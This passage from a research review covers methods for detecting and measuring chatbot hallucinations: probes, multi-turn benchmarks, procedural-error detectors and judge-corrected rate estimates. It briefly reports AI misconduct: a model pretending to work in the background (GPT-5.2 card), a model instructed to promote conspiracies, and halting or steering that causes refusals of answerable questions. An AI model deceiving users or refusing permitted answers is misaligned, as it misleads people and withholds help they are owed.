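Halting removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the correct ones. The other four models lost between 46% and 71% of their correct answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that reducing errors meaningfully also loses about half the correct answers, which they consider impractical for users who expect help as well as accuracy.

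If a wrong answer loses one point, halting raises the net score from −34 to about 0, the same as declining every question. With a larger penalty, declining every question would score higher than halting. When Kalai and colleagues compared two answers with GPT-5 on the same benchmark, they lost only about one in seven correct answers, but GPT-5 is a much stronger model, so the methods may not differ much.

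Halting suits short answers better than long ones. Stopping a five-paragraph answer at one doubtful date would cut off everything after it, including correct and useful information. A chatbot that displays each word immediately might also show part of a false date before the highest-scoring token appears, so it would need to delay its output by a few words.

### False relations between real entities

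A sentence can be false even if every entity in it is real. For example, the annotating model marked the claim that Senator Henry Jackson's opposition kept the US Senate from ratifying a treaty. Jackson and the Senate both existed, so if the claim is false, the error is in how it connects them.

The annotating model sometimes marked the whole phrase for such errors, but most labels were much shorter, with a median of five tokens, and 90% had 13 or fewer. The probe therefore had relatively few examples of false relations to learn from. Obeso and colleagues call this the core limitation of their approach. They found similar scores for dates, people and other types of entity, but those scores don't show how often the probe misses a false relation.

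In the Air Canada turn, the probe might have flagged "90 days". The more serious error was the claim that someone who had already travelled could apply, which contains no invented name or number. The probe also wasn't trained to detect contradictions with a supplied document. It could therefore miss a support chatbot's error that a simple comparison with the help page would catch.

### Neural probes and corrections

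Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe's single weighted sum with a small neural network of several layers, which can learn more complicated patterns. They trained it on the dataset from Obeso and colleagues, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B. On long factual answers, its AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe, but recall at a 10% false positive rate was nearly the same, at 70% compared with 69%. On medical answers, the linear probe had the higher AUC, at 0.96 compared with 0.95.

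Those scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Liang and Wang score tokens while Obeso and colleagues score entities. Obeso and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.84 for a linear probe on the same model and type of question. Liang and Wang's published results may also contain mistakes, because the accuracy column repeats the AUC column exactly, although the two measure different things. Their paper is weak evidence that a more complicated probe is worth using.

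In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire went further and had the model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, repair flagged claims. One probe finds the entities as the model writes, and another estimates whether each is a hallucination. When the second probe's score is high enough, the system pauses the answer and prompts the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. It can then insert the model's response into the answer and let the model continue.

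The second probe had an AUC of 0.94 in validation, where a stronger model had marked the entities for it. In streaming use, the first probe chose the entities, and further training had changed the model. There, 85% of the second probe's flags were correct (precision), and the system caught 56% of the hallucinations (recall). The model corrected 22% of the hallucinations it caught, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the other 42%.

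The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 points of this to training, in which other probes rewarded good corrections and retractions. Another 13 points came from repairs to the flagged claims. The remaining 35 points came from the inserted repairs' effect on the rest of the answer, probably because the model wrote more cautiously once they were in the text. Answers with inserted repairs averaged about 59 checkable claims, compared with 64 from the original model, so the system kept far more of each answer than halting would.

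This performance required 32 repair attempts per flagged claim, which adds computation and possibly delay. Repeated repairs also occasionally caused the rest of an answer to degenerate. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the training data and graded the final answers, so the 58% may partly reflect Gemini's errors, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

### Falsehood or unfamiliarity

A model may process an unfamiliar name differently from a familiar one, whether or not the sentence containing the name is true. A probe could learn only this difference and still score well on a test where most errors concern obscure subjects.

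*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found internal signals of whether Google's Gemma 2 models know about an entity. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each hidden state into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active almost only for entities the model could recall facts about, such as LeBron James, and another was active almost only for those it couldn't, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown. Both features worked for athletes, films, songs and cities.

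These features also affected the model's answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and in one example it refused to say where LeBron James was born. With a stronger "known" feature, it invented a birth date for Wilson Brown. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer unless features for known entities suppress the refusal. Such features could help detect knowledge gaps, but a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact the user wants.

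Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested how well probes detect errors about familiar subjects. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has often seen the two names together. In the paper's example, the same association gives a correct answer about where he studied. To identify such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They counted an error as based on a learned association if this changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer.

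With Llama-3-8B, the best probe had an AUC of 0.93 for errors without a strong association, but only 0.69 for errors with one. Two other probes scored 0.65 and 0.58 on errors with a strong association. These errors made up about 1% of all answers for the least popular subjects and 14% for the most popular. For the most popular subjects, they were nearly three in ten of the errors. The tests used only short prompts and two small models, so the proportions could be different in conversations.

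Probes also seem to detect more than unfamiliarity. The language model Azaria and Mitchell used gave the common phrase "The Earth is flat" a fairly high probability, but their classifier gave it only a 3% chance of being true. Unusual wording can still mislead the classifier. It gave the true but oddly worded "Kevin Durant is basketeer" a 5% chance, which rose to 99% when "basketeer" was replaced with "a basketball player".

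The mathematics results support the same conclusion, since a wrong calculation need not contain an unfamiliar name. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.86 on mathematics, despite training only on factual answers. However, it may have detected the model's uncertainty about the solution, because semantic entropy also did fairly well, at 0.79. Probes can also fail on kinds of data that their training didn't cover. *PARALLAX* (2026), which includes a probe called DRIFT, examines how much of a detector's score comes from the way researchers built the benchmark.

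Probes seem to detect mainly whether a model is recalling something or guessing, and to a lesser extent whether the result is true. They should be most useful for catching invented citations and invented details about obscure people. They are a weaker safeguard when a chatbot applies a real rule to the wrong kind of ticket, because both are familiar to the model. Cheang and colleagues recommend also checking outside sources to catch such errors.

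## Evidence from the turns before and after

A turn can look correct by itself but be wrong given the rest of the conversation. It may contradict an earlier turn or skip a step in a procedure the chatbot should follow, or the user's next message may point out a mistake. A detector can find all of this in the text of the conversation, so it also works when the chatbot runs on a closed model.

### Contradictions and errors that build on errors

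In *DiaHalu*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks whether the 101 bus runs on Saturdays. The chatbot says no, because the bus has a regular check that day. The user then asks which days it runs, and the chatbot answers that it runs every day. Either answer could be true by itself, but they contradict each other, so a detector can tell that at least one is false without seeing the timetable.

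A contradiction between two turns doesn't show which one is wrong. If Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot a second time and it had said that passengers can't apply for a bereavement fare after travel, the new turn would have contradicted the old one and been right. A detector that always treated the newer turn as the error would have blocked the correction. A contradiction is a good reason to look up the disputed fact, or to show the user that the chatbot has given two answers.

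Errors can also carry forward into later turns. In another DiaHalu dialogue, the chatbot says that 16.043 divided by 4.211 is 3.5, although it is about 3.81. The user then asks it to add 3, and it answers 6.5. The addition is correct, so a detector that read only the last question and answer would find no mistake.

Chen and colleagues collected 1,103 dialogues by having two copies of ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4 talk to each other about facts, everyday tasks, mathematics and personal matters. Annotators found errors in 43% of the dialogues and sorted them into five types: false statements, contradictions, irrelevant remarks, too much trust in earlier turns, and faulty reasoning. Not all of these are hallucinations in the sense of false or unsupported claims. GPT-4 was the best detector at the time but found only 38% of the faulty dialogues.

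The researchers also tested whether errors lead to more errors. In the faulty dialogues, they checked whether each round after the first contained an error and whether any earlier round did. Rounds with both a current and an earlier error were more common than rounds with only one or the other, and their share rose as the conversation went on. But this share would tend to rise even if errors had no effect on each other, because later rounds have more rounds before them that could contain an error. A better test would compare the error rate after an earlier error with the rate when all earlier rounds were correct, on equally hard questions.

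### Three turns with citations

*HalluHard* provides newer evidence from longer answers. It starts conversations from 950 questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and writes follow-up questions until the chatbot has answered three times. The chatbot sees the whole conversation each time and is instructed to cite a source for every factual claim.

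The judging method for the first three subjects has four steps:

1. A language model extracts claims together with their citations. The main tests used up to five claims per turn.
2. The system searches the web for evidence, up to five times, and stops once the model decides that it has enough.
3. It opens the most promising sources, including PDFs, and selects the relevant passages.
4. The model decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

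Reading the full source matters because a real citation can accompany an invented detail. For example, one claim correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but wrongly describes its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

The researchers compared the judge with two people who labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers. The judge matched their agreed labels 97% of the time on whether the source existed and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two people had agreed with each other about 93% of the time on each question. For programming, the judge checks for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist, and marks the whole turn as hallucinated if it finds one.

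In February 2026, the best configuration was Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, which had an average hallucination rate of 30%, compared with 60% without search. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had rates of 38% with search and 54% without. Newer models have replaced these, and the questions are deliberately hard, so the rates don't describe everyday conversations today.

Search helped much more with finding real sources than with describing them accurately. On research questions, it cut Opus 4.5's rate of incorrect references from 39% to 7%, but the cited source still didn't support nearly 30% of claims.

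The hallucination rate rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine, and fell in programming. The researchers suggest that a model treats its own earlier mistakes as facts. In the research conversations, 4–20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. The programming conversations narrowed from a broad request to build something to a question about one function, which gave the model less opportunity to make things up.

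If follow-up questions can become easier in programming, they can become harder in law, research and medicine, which may explain some of the rise there. The repeated references are more direct evidence that mistakes carry over, but only a minority of the bad references from the first turn were repeated.

They also suggest a use for checks that are too slow to run before the user reads an answer. A system could check the first turn while the user writes the next message, then remove a bad reference from the conversation before the model repeats it. This would not help someone who had already acted on the first answer, but the error would be less likely to spread.

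### Detectors that read the earlier conversation

In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) built a detector for chatbots that advise Indian consumers on complaints and their legal rights. Detectors designed for single questions did poorly here because they compared every sentence with the retrieved documents. In one conversation, for example, LettuceDetect flagged the chatbot's polite phrases and a question about whether the user had evidence.

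HalluDetect instead works as follows:

1. It retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot used and summarises the earlier conversation.
2. A language model compares the turn with the documents and the summary, then lists statements that seem contradicted or unsupported, with its reasons.
3. The model rates the severity of each problem from 1 to 5, and the system drops anything below 4.
4. The system reports the remaining statements and where they appear in the conversation.

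For example, a user asked about consumer courts in the state of Tripura. The chatbot named the state commission and its city, gave two phone numbers and offered further help. The documents contained none of this, so the model listed all three items. It rated the commission 4, the phone numbers 5 and the offer 1, and the offer's low rating removed it from the report. The ratings reflect how much harm a statement could do if it were false, not how likely it is to be false, so the phone numbers may have been correct despite their rating of 5.

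The researchers tested the detector on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot, averaging about seven turns and four hallucinations each. They ran it with two language models and compared it with LettuceDetect and HHEM, another detector for retrieved text.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54% | 94% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 81% |
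| LettuceDetect | 31% | 97% |
| HHEM 2.1 | 28% | 98% |

HalluDetect raised far fewer false alarms, but nearly half of its flags were still wrong. Its measured recall may also be too high, because annotators used HalluDetect when labelling the conversations and may have overlooked errors it missed.

In one false alarm, the detector flagged the email address on a complaint letter because the legal documents didn't contain it, but the user had supplied the address earlier. A summary of the conversation can easily lose such a detail, so a detector should probably keep names, numbers and addresses word for word. The detector also missed a false address that the chatbot gave for an Air India office in Bangalore.

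Anaokar and colleagues estimate that HalluDetect needs about 1,390 seconds per conversation, compared with 550 for the chatbot itself. The estimate assumes that a model reads text as slowly as it writes, so the actual delay should be shorter. Even so, the detector needs 23 model calls per conversation, so it suits offline review better than a check before each turn. The researchers used it offline to compare five chatbot designs in simulated conversations. A basic design produced 0.82 hallucinations per turn, and one that divided the work among several specialised roles produced 0.42. Because the detector raises so many false alarms, the ranking of the designs is more informative than the exact rates.

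In *Temporal Graph Network*, Rathore, Aneesh and Singh (2026) tried an approach that needs less compute. They turn each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then connect messages that follow each other or mention the same name. A small neural network passes information along these connections, combines the results and assigns the dialogue to one of DiaHalu's five error types or to none.

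The gain over an earlier graph-based method was small and uneven. Accuracy at separating faulty dialogues from correct ones rose from 43% to 61%, but the F1 score fell from 0.60 to 0.53. The earlier method is also a very weak baseline. Since 43% of DiaHalu's dialogues contain an error, flagging every dialogue would give the same accuracy and F1 score as the earlier method. Flagging none would give an accuracy of 57%, only four points below the new method.

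The new detector found just 2% of the dialogues labelled as contradictory, although links between related messages should help most in detecting this type. DiaHalu contains few contradictory dialogues for training. The detector also missed a dialogue in which a user asked about a fictional Harvard professor called Chen Li and the chatbot praised the professor's work on biomaterials. The detector gave that turn the most weight but still classified the dialogue as factual.

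### What the user's reaction can reveal

A user may have information that the detector lacks, so their next message can provide evidence about a turn that passed every earlier check. However, a given reaction often has several possible causes.

| Reaction | What it may reveal | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A correction, such as "Your website says the opposite" | A false claim and a source that contradicts it | The user is mistaken |
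| The same question in other words | The answer missed the point or lacked the information | The user wants more detail |
| A complaint or a request for a person | The answer didn't help | The answer was right but unwelcome |
| A low rating | The user was dissatisfied | The tone, the delay or the company's policy |

Corrections are the most useful of these because they often identify the disputed claim. If a user writes that the bereavement page rules out refunds after travel, the system can retrieve the page and compare it with the earlier turn. It shouldn't simply agree, since the user could have misread the page. An operator can also save disputed turns for later test sets.

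Ratings are easy to count but measure satisfaction rather than truth. A promise of a refund within 90 days would probably please a grieving customer more than the correct answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. Participants who heard arguments for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard arguments against it. The model was following instructions to mislead, so these weren't hallucinations, but the result shows that false content can earn better ratings.

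If few users leave ratings, an operator could try to predict them. Choi, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Multiple Metrics for Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Conversations*, proposed a method at Amazon that avoids large language models, so that it would be fast enough to monitor live traffic. It combines six cheap measures of how closely a turn matches the retrieved document. Their own contribution, Conversational Information Utility (CIU), adds up the words that the turn shares with the document:

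CIU = Σ (1 − position/length)/frequency − 0.005 × characters

A word that the turn shares with the document counts for more if it comes early in the turn and for less if it has already appeared often in the conversation. The last term subtracts a penalty for reading effort. Suppose a ten-word turn of 50 characters shares its second and fifth words with the document, and neither has come up before. The words contribute 0.8 and 0.5, and subtracting 0.25 for reading effort gives a total of 1.05 before any scaling.

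A small network then learns how to weight the six measures for each turn. In one example, a learned measure of relevance gave a remark about Zimbabwe's president the lowest possible score, while annotators rated it 3.66. The combined method predicted 3.33 because other measures had detected some overlap with the document.

On one set of conversations, the combined predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the overall ratings, compared with 0.42 for CIU alone. On a second set, the figures were 0.53 and 0.48. But each test used only 50 turns at a time, and the ratings came from annotators judging old dialogues, not from the people in the conversations. Choi and colleagues didn't test the method on live traffic.

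Word overlap is also a poor guide to truth. "You can apply after travel" and "You can't apply after travel" share nearly all their words with the bereavement page. A predicted rating could help an operator find dull or irrelevant turns, much like the quality score Higgins and colleagues developed for customer-service chatbots, but it would probably miss the error that cost Moffatt money.

### Errors that users don't notice

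The main weakness of user reactions is that they depend on users noticing an error and reporting it. If users notice 40% of false turns and react to a quarter of those, their reactions reveal only 10% of the errors. If 50 of 1,000 turns were false, the operator would see five justified complaints. If users also complained about 2% of the other 950 turns, the operator would see 19 unjustified ones as well.

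Users' reactions also come at least one turn after the answer, and sometimes much later. Moffatt had no obvious reason to object during the chat, because the answer was clear and welcome. The dispute started only after he had spent the money.

A chatbot's conversational style can make its errors harder to notice. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar for Penn State. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and received an answer containing false information, written in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants found the more conversational version more credible, even when the content was absurd, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy for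 treating cancer.

The experiment also varied whether participants could check the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it, some could choose to click, and some had no such option. The icon alone didn't make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button. Nearly half of the participants who could choose to check did so. They may have been more doubtful already, so the optional button may not have caused all of the difference.

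Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that some people always fact-checked a chatbot's answers and others never did, even with tools available. A warmer chatbot also led users to agree with more wrong answers. An operator who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly from users who check, and a warmer tone could reduce complaints without reducing errors.

Style doesn't always have this effect. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had participants take a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help and found that politeness made them less susceptible to its hallucinations. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because politeness, warmth and a conversational manner differ, as did the tasks. An operator can't assume that every friendly style makes users less critical, but still can't treat a lack of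 complaints as evidence of accuracy.

### When the conversation leaves its procedure

A chatbot can fail without making a false claim about the world. It may skip a required question, repeat a step or start a different task from the one the user wants. *DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, October 2026) calls this procedural hallucination: the conversation departs from its intended process, but each message still sounds fluent and plausible.

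They describe a procedure by four parts: the states (S) a conversation can be in, the actions (A) the chatbot can take, a rule (δ) that determines the next state from the current one and the user's message, and the goal (O). An error can affect any of these parts. In their simplified example, a user called Mark wants to book an apartment viewing and has just given his name.

| Problem | What the chatbot does next | Part affected |
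|---|---|---|
| None | Asks which apartment he wants to view | None |
| Wrong procedure | Starts a search for apartments and asks for his budget | S, A and δ |
| Wrong step | Says the viewing is booked | δ |
| Wrong goal | Suggests that he try co-living instead | O |
| Conflicting goal | Asks him to confirm that his name is Mark | O, in part |

To study these errors, Burdisso and colleagues needed conversations in which they knew exactly where the problem began. They had the open model Gemma4-31B play both the chatbot and the user, producing 2,134 conversations that followed written procedures for 24 tasks, such as booking a hotel or making a doctor's appointment.

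They then made faulty versions by "forking" each conversation. They ran it again with the same random seed, so that the opening stayed the same apart from occasional small changes in wording. Just before a chosen turn, they gave the chatbot an instruction that caused one of the four problems. If T is the number of chatbot turns, the four forks start at turns

t = 1 + round((k − 1) × T/4), for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4

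A conversation with eight chatbot turns has forks at turns 1, 3, 5 and 7. With four problems at each of these four positions, each conversation has 16 faulty versions, and there are 36,278 conversations in total.

Thirty volunteers checked 428 of the conversations. When the researchers told them what the inserted instruction was, they recognised its effect in 91% of the forks. They placed the start of the problem within one chatbot turn of its true position in 77% of cases, so the labels are good, but people don't always agree with them exactly.

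The dataset also supports two offline uses. One is comparing a set of conversations with an earlier set to see whether a new model handles them differently. The researchers' measure for this maps the usual steps and checks how well each set fits the map. When they used it to rank sets of forks by how early the problem began, the rank correlation was 0.88, and it performed about as well as two older measures did.

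For comparing two individual conversations, they match each message in one to the most similar message in the other. If P and R are the average similarities in the two directions, the distance is

1 − 2PR/(P + R)

This ranked forks better than comparing summaries of whole conversations, with correlations of 0.81–0.85 instead of 0.52–0.75. But the tested version ignores the order of messages, which is a serious gap in a measure of procedure. Two conversations with the same messages in a different order would have a distance of zero.

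### Detecting the wrong step as it happens

The streaming detector looks for unusual sequences of messages while a conversation is still going on. It doesn't need a written procedure, because it learns the normal order from earlier conversations:

1. It converts every message from correct conversations into a list of numbers and groups similar messages. One group might contain requests for a name, and another confirmations of a booking.
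2. It counts how often each group follows the two before it, and uses these counts to estimate probabilities.
3. During a new conversation, it assigns each message to the nearest group and looks up the probability p of that group at that point.
4. It raises an alarm at the first message whose p is below a threshold.

Suppose that after the chatbot asks for a name and the user gives it, 70% of past conversations continue with a question about the apartment and 0.1% with a confirmed booking. With a threshold of 1%, the detector would accept the question and flag the confirmation.

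A second version flags a sudden rise in surprise, −log p, from one message to the next. In the same example, the confirmation has a surprise of 6.9. If the user's message before it had a surprise of 0.2, the rise is 6.7.

The researchers set each threshold so that the detector would flag about 5% of the correct conversations it had learned from. They then tested the detector, and variants of it that account for how clearly a message fits its group, on new conversations. For comparison, they gave five open language models the complete conversation, with or without the written procedure, and asked them to find the first wrong turn.

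| Method | Faulty conversations flagged | Correct conversations flagged | Average distance from the true start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming detectors | 93–95% | 12–16% | 1.9–2.2 messages |
| LLM judges with the whole conversation | 72–83% | 10–30% | 4.5–6.5 messages |
| LLM judges with the procedure as well | 93–97% | 17–82% | 1.8–2.6 messages |

The distances count messages from both speakers, so two messages are about one exchange. Always guessing the first message would have been off by 5.6 messages on average. Without the procedure, most of the LLM judges located the problem only slightly better than that, or worse. With it, the best judge was slightly more accurate than the streaming detectors, but it could work only after the conversation had ended.

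However, the simple detector had an important advantage because it had learned from correct conversations about the same tasks, written by the same model, while the judges received no examples. A stronger judge with a few good conversations in its prompt might do much better. The result shows that knowing the normal procedure matters a great deal, and that a system can learn it from past conversations instead of a written description.

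The average distance doesn't distinguish early alarms from late ones. An alarm two messages late may still prevent a wrong booking, but one two messages early interrupts a conversation that is going well. The detectors were also slower to locate conflicting goals, averaging about four messages away, compared with less than two for the other problems. A request to confirm a name looks normal the first time and becomes suspicious only when the chatbot keeps confirming every detail.

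The user's reaction, rather than the chatbot's mistake, may trigger some alarms. The detector reads both speakers' messages, and in the simplified example Mark responds to the premature booking with "What?! Which one?!" Such a reply is rare in correct conversations, so it could raise an alarm one message after the error. Real users may be slower to object than a language model playing a user.

The test conversations are all simulated, and each contains only one problem, which starts at a known point. Real customers change their minds, ask two things at once and return to earlier questions. A chatbot that correctly follows a customer from a booking to a cancellation could trigger an alarm because few earlier conversations took that path. Burdisso and colleagues advise against using a detector in high-stakes settings, such as medical intake, if it has been tested only on this data and not in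 those settings.

### Whether to call it hallucination

A turn that ignores the required next step is arguably a hallucination, because a chatbot's instructions are a kind of source and the turn departs from them much as an unsupported claim departs from a document. DiaHalu also defines hallucination broadly, counting irrelevant remarks as hallucinations.

But neither a suggestion to try co-living nor a request to confirm a name contains a claim that could be false. Counting them as hallucinations would make a reported hallucination rate even harder to interpret and would combine problems that need different fixes. For example, updating a help page won't stop a chatbot from asking for the same name six times. *HalluHard* similarly separates reasoning and retrieval errors from hallucination because they involve different abilities. "Procedural error" is a clearer name for a truthful turn in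 the wrong place.

Some turns both skip a step and make a false claim, for example by telling Mark that his viewing is booked when he hasn't chosen an apartment. Checking the booking system would catch the false claim, and the streaming detector could catch the skipped step without access to that system.

Conversely, the streaming detector can miss a false claim that comes at an expected point in the conversation. When Moffatt asked about bereavement fares, the chatbot misstated the refund rule and linked to a page about it. A question followed by an explanation and a link is normal in a support conversation, so the detector would probably not have flagged the false claim.

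## Estimating how often a deployed chatbot hallucinates

Operators can't estimate from user complaints how often a chatbot hallucinates, because users report too few errors. They can instead have an LLM judge grade a sample of turns. The judge doesn't need to be as accurate for estimating a rate as for flagging individual turns, because only the total has to be right.

Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 turns, of which 93 contain a false claim. The judge flags 75 of these and wrongly flags 45 of the others. If the chatbot showed a warning on every flagged turn, 38% of the warnings would be wrong, and 18 turns with false claims would have no warning. But an operator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can use the 120 flags to calculate that 93 turns contain a false claim.

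Without a judge, people would have to check about 1,800 random turns to estimate a hallucination rate near 5% to within one percentage point, and they would have to do it again for every new model. If a judge checks the turns, people still have to label a sample to measure its error rates, but they can reuse that measurement as long as those rates stay the same.

### Claims, turns or conversations

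The fullest published example is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests. OpenAI had four models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing enabled. A judge with web access then extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. These are OpenAI's results:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
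|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Newer models have replaced all four, but the table still shows how much the error rate depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, 29% of answers would contain at least one error. Only 4.8% of answers contained a major error, so most of the errors were probably minor or concentrated in a few answers.

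The last column helps identify models that make fewer errors by saying less. The share of claims that were wrong was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, while 44% fewer of its answers had a major error. It also made about 16% fewer claims per answer, which may explain part of the larger drop.

The reverse happened with GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that its claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that only 3% fewer answers contained an error, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer. Suppose the first figure means that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%. If an old model makes ten claims per answer and gets 5% of them wrong, 40% of its answers contain an error. If a new model gets only 3.85% wrong but makes 12.5 claims per answer, 39% of its answers still contain an error.

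An operator who wants to know how many customers receive a false answer should count the conversations that contain one. If 2% of turns contain a false claim and the errors are independent, about 18% of ten-turn conversations contain at least one. The share is lower if errors cluster in the same conversations, for example because the chatbot repeats an earlier mistake.

The estimated rate also depends on what counts as an error. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking has a hallucination rate below 1% in five subject areas, including law and finance, when it can browse. It also reports that the model was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic. Deception in this count includes inventing facts or citations and pretending to work in the background, but excludes falsehoods that the model's reasoning treats as true, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

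### All traffic or hard cases

A random sample of all traffic shows how often users encounter hallucinations. A sample of hard cases contains more errors, so it can reveal a difference between two models with fewer labels, but it doesn't give the rate in ordinary use.

The choice of prompts can also affect how large an improvement appears. On prompts from two public factuality tests, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3. On the production prompts, its share of wrong claims was only 2.8 times lower. OpenAI also used a different judging procedure for the public tests, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

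OpenAI's more recent hallucination tests use hard cases. For the test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, the company took ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, removed identifying details, and had the new model answer. It then measured

- how often the answer contained any error
- how often the answer repeated the specific error that the user had flagged

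If Moffatt had flagged Air Canada's "90 days" and a new model said "60 days", the answer would count as an error on the first measure but not on the second, which counts only repeats of the flagged error. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. The gap may exist because Sol made new errors in place of some old ones.

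OpenAI used the same test in September. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged ones, especially on settings that allow little reasoning. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in production.

In theory, the test also gives any new model a small edge because it consists of existing models' known failures, as the blogger thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5*. If two models make equally many errors but on different questions, a test built from the older one's errors will make the newer one look better. The test also leaves out errors that no user noticed, so a good result provides little information about those.

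### Correcting for the judge's errors

In *Introducing GPT-5.2*, OpenAI acknowledges that the models it uses to detect errors may make errors themselves. To check the model that judged GPT-5, OpenAI had people assess the same claims independently, and they agreed with the model 75% of the time. When they disagreed, OpenAI found that the model tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

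That is reassuring about missed errors, but you can't correct an estimate using an agreement rate alone. Suppose 50 of 100 claims are wrong. One judge catches 95% of the wrong claims but also flags 45% of the correct ones. Another catches 55% and flags only 5% of the correct ones. Both are right about 75 claims, but the error rate is 70% based on the first judge's flags and 30% based on the second's.

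The correction therefore requires two numbers. Sensitivity (Se) is another name for recall. Specificity (Sp) is 1 minus the false positive rate, or the share of good turns that the judge leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If π is the true rate of bad turns, the judge flags a share

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

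The first part is the bad turns it catches, and the second is the good turns it flags by mistake. Collecting the terms with π gives

p = (Se + Sp − 1) × π + (1 − Sp)

and solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If the judge flags 12% of turns, the estimated true rate depends on its errors as follows:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 9.3% |
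| 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.9% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 10.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 8.2% |

Lowering specificity by five points cuts the estimate by more than two thirds, while raising sensitivity by 20 points cuts it by only a quarter. Specificity matters more because most turns are good, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many mistaken flags. With a specificity of 0.90, about 97 of the 120 flags per 1,000 turns are false alarms. With a specificity below 0.88, the formula gives a negative rate, a sign that the specificity figure doesn't fit the traffic.

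To measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people label a calibration set, a sample of turns that the judge also grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a range as well as the corrected rate, and the range can be wide. Suppose the calibration set has 200 good turns and the judge flags ten of them. The judge's measured specificity is 95%, but with so few turns the true value could plausibly be from 91% to 97%. Even if the sensitivity were exactly 80%, the corrected rate could be from about 4% to 12%.

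*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a different task, judging whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random set of papers and slightly different values for sensitivity and specificity, and reported the middle 95% of the results as a range. An operator could do the same with conversations instead of papers.

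A poor judge makes the correction unreliable. If Se + Sp − 1 is close to zero, the judge flags good turns almost as often as bad ones, and small errors in the calibration produce large changes in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers a method that starts from the human labels:

estimated rate = human rate on labelled turns + λ × (judge's rate on other turns − judge's rate on labelled turns)

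Suppose people find errors in 8% of the labelled turns, while the judge flags 11% of those turns and 12% of the rest. If λ is 1, the estimate is 9%. In practice, the researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as stable as possible, so a less informative judge has less influence.

Both methods treat the human labels as correct. In OpenAI's check, people apparently missed some errors that the judge found. Calibrating against such labels would count those correct flags as false alarms, which would lower the measured specificity and could make the corrected rate too low.

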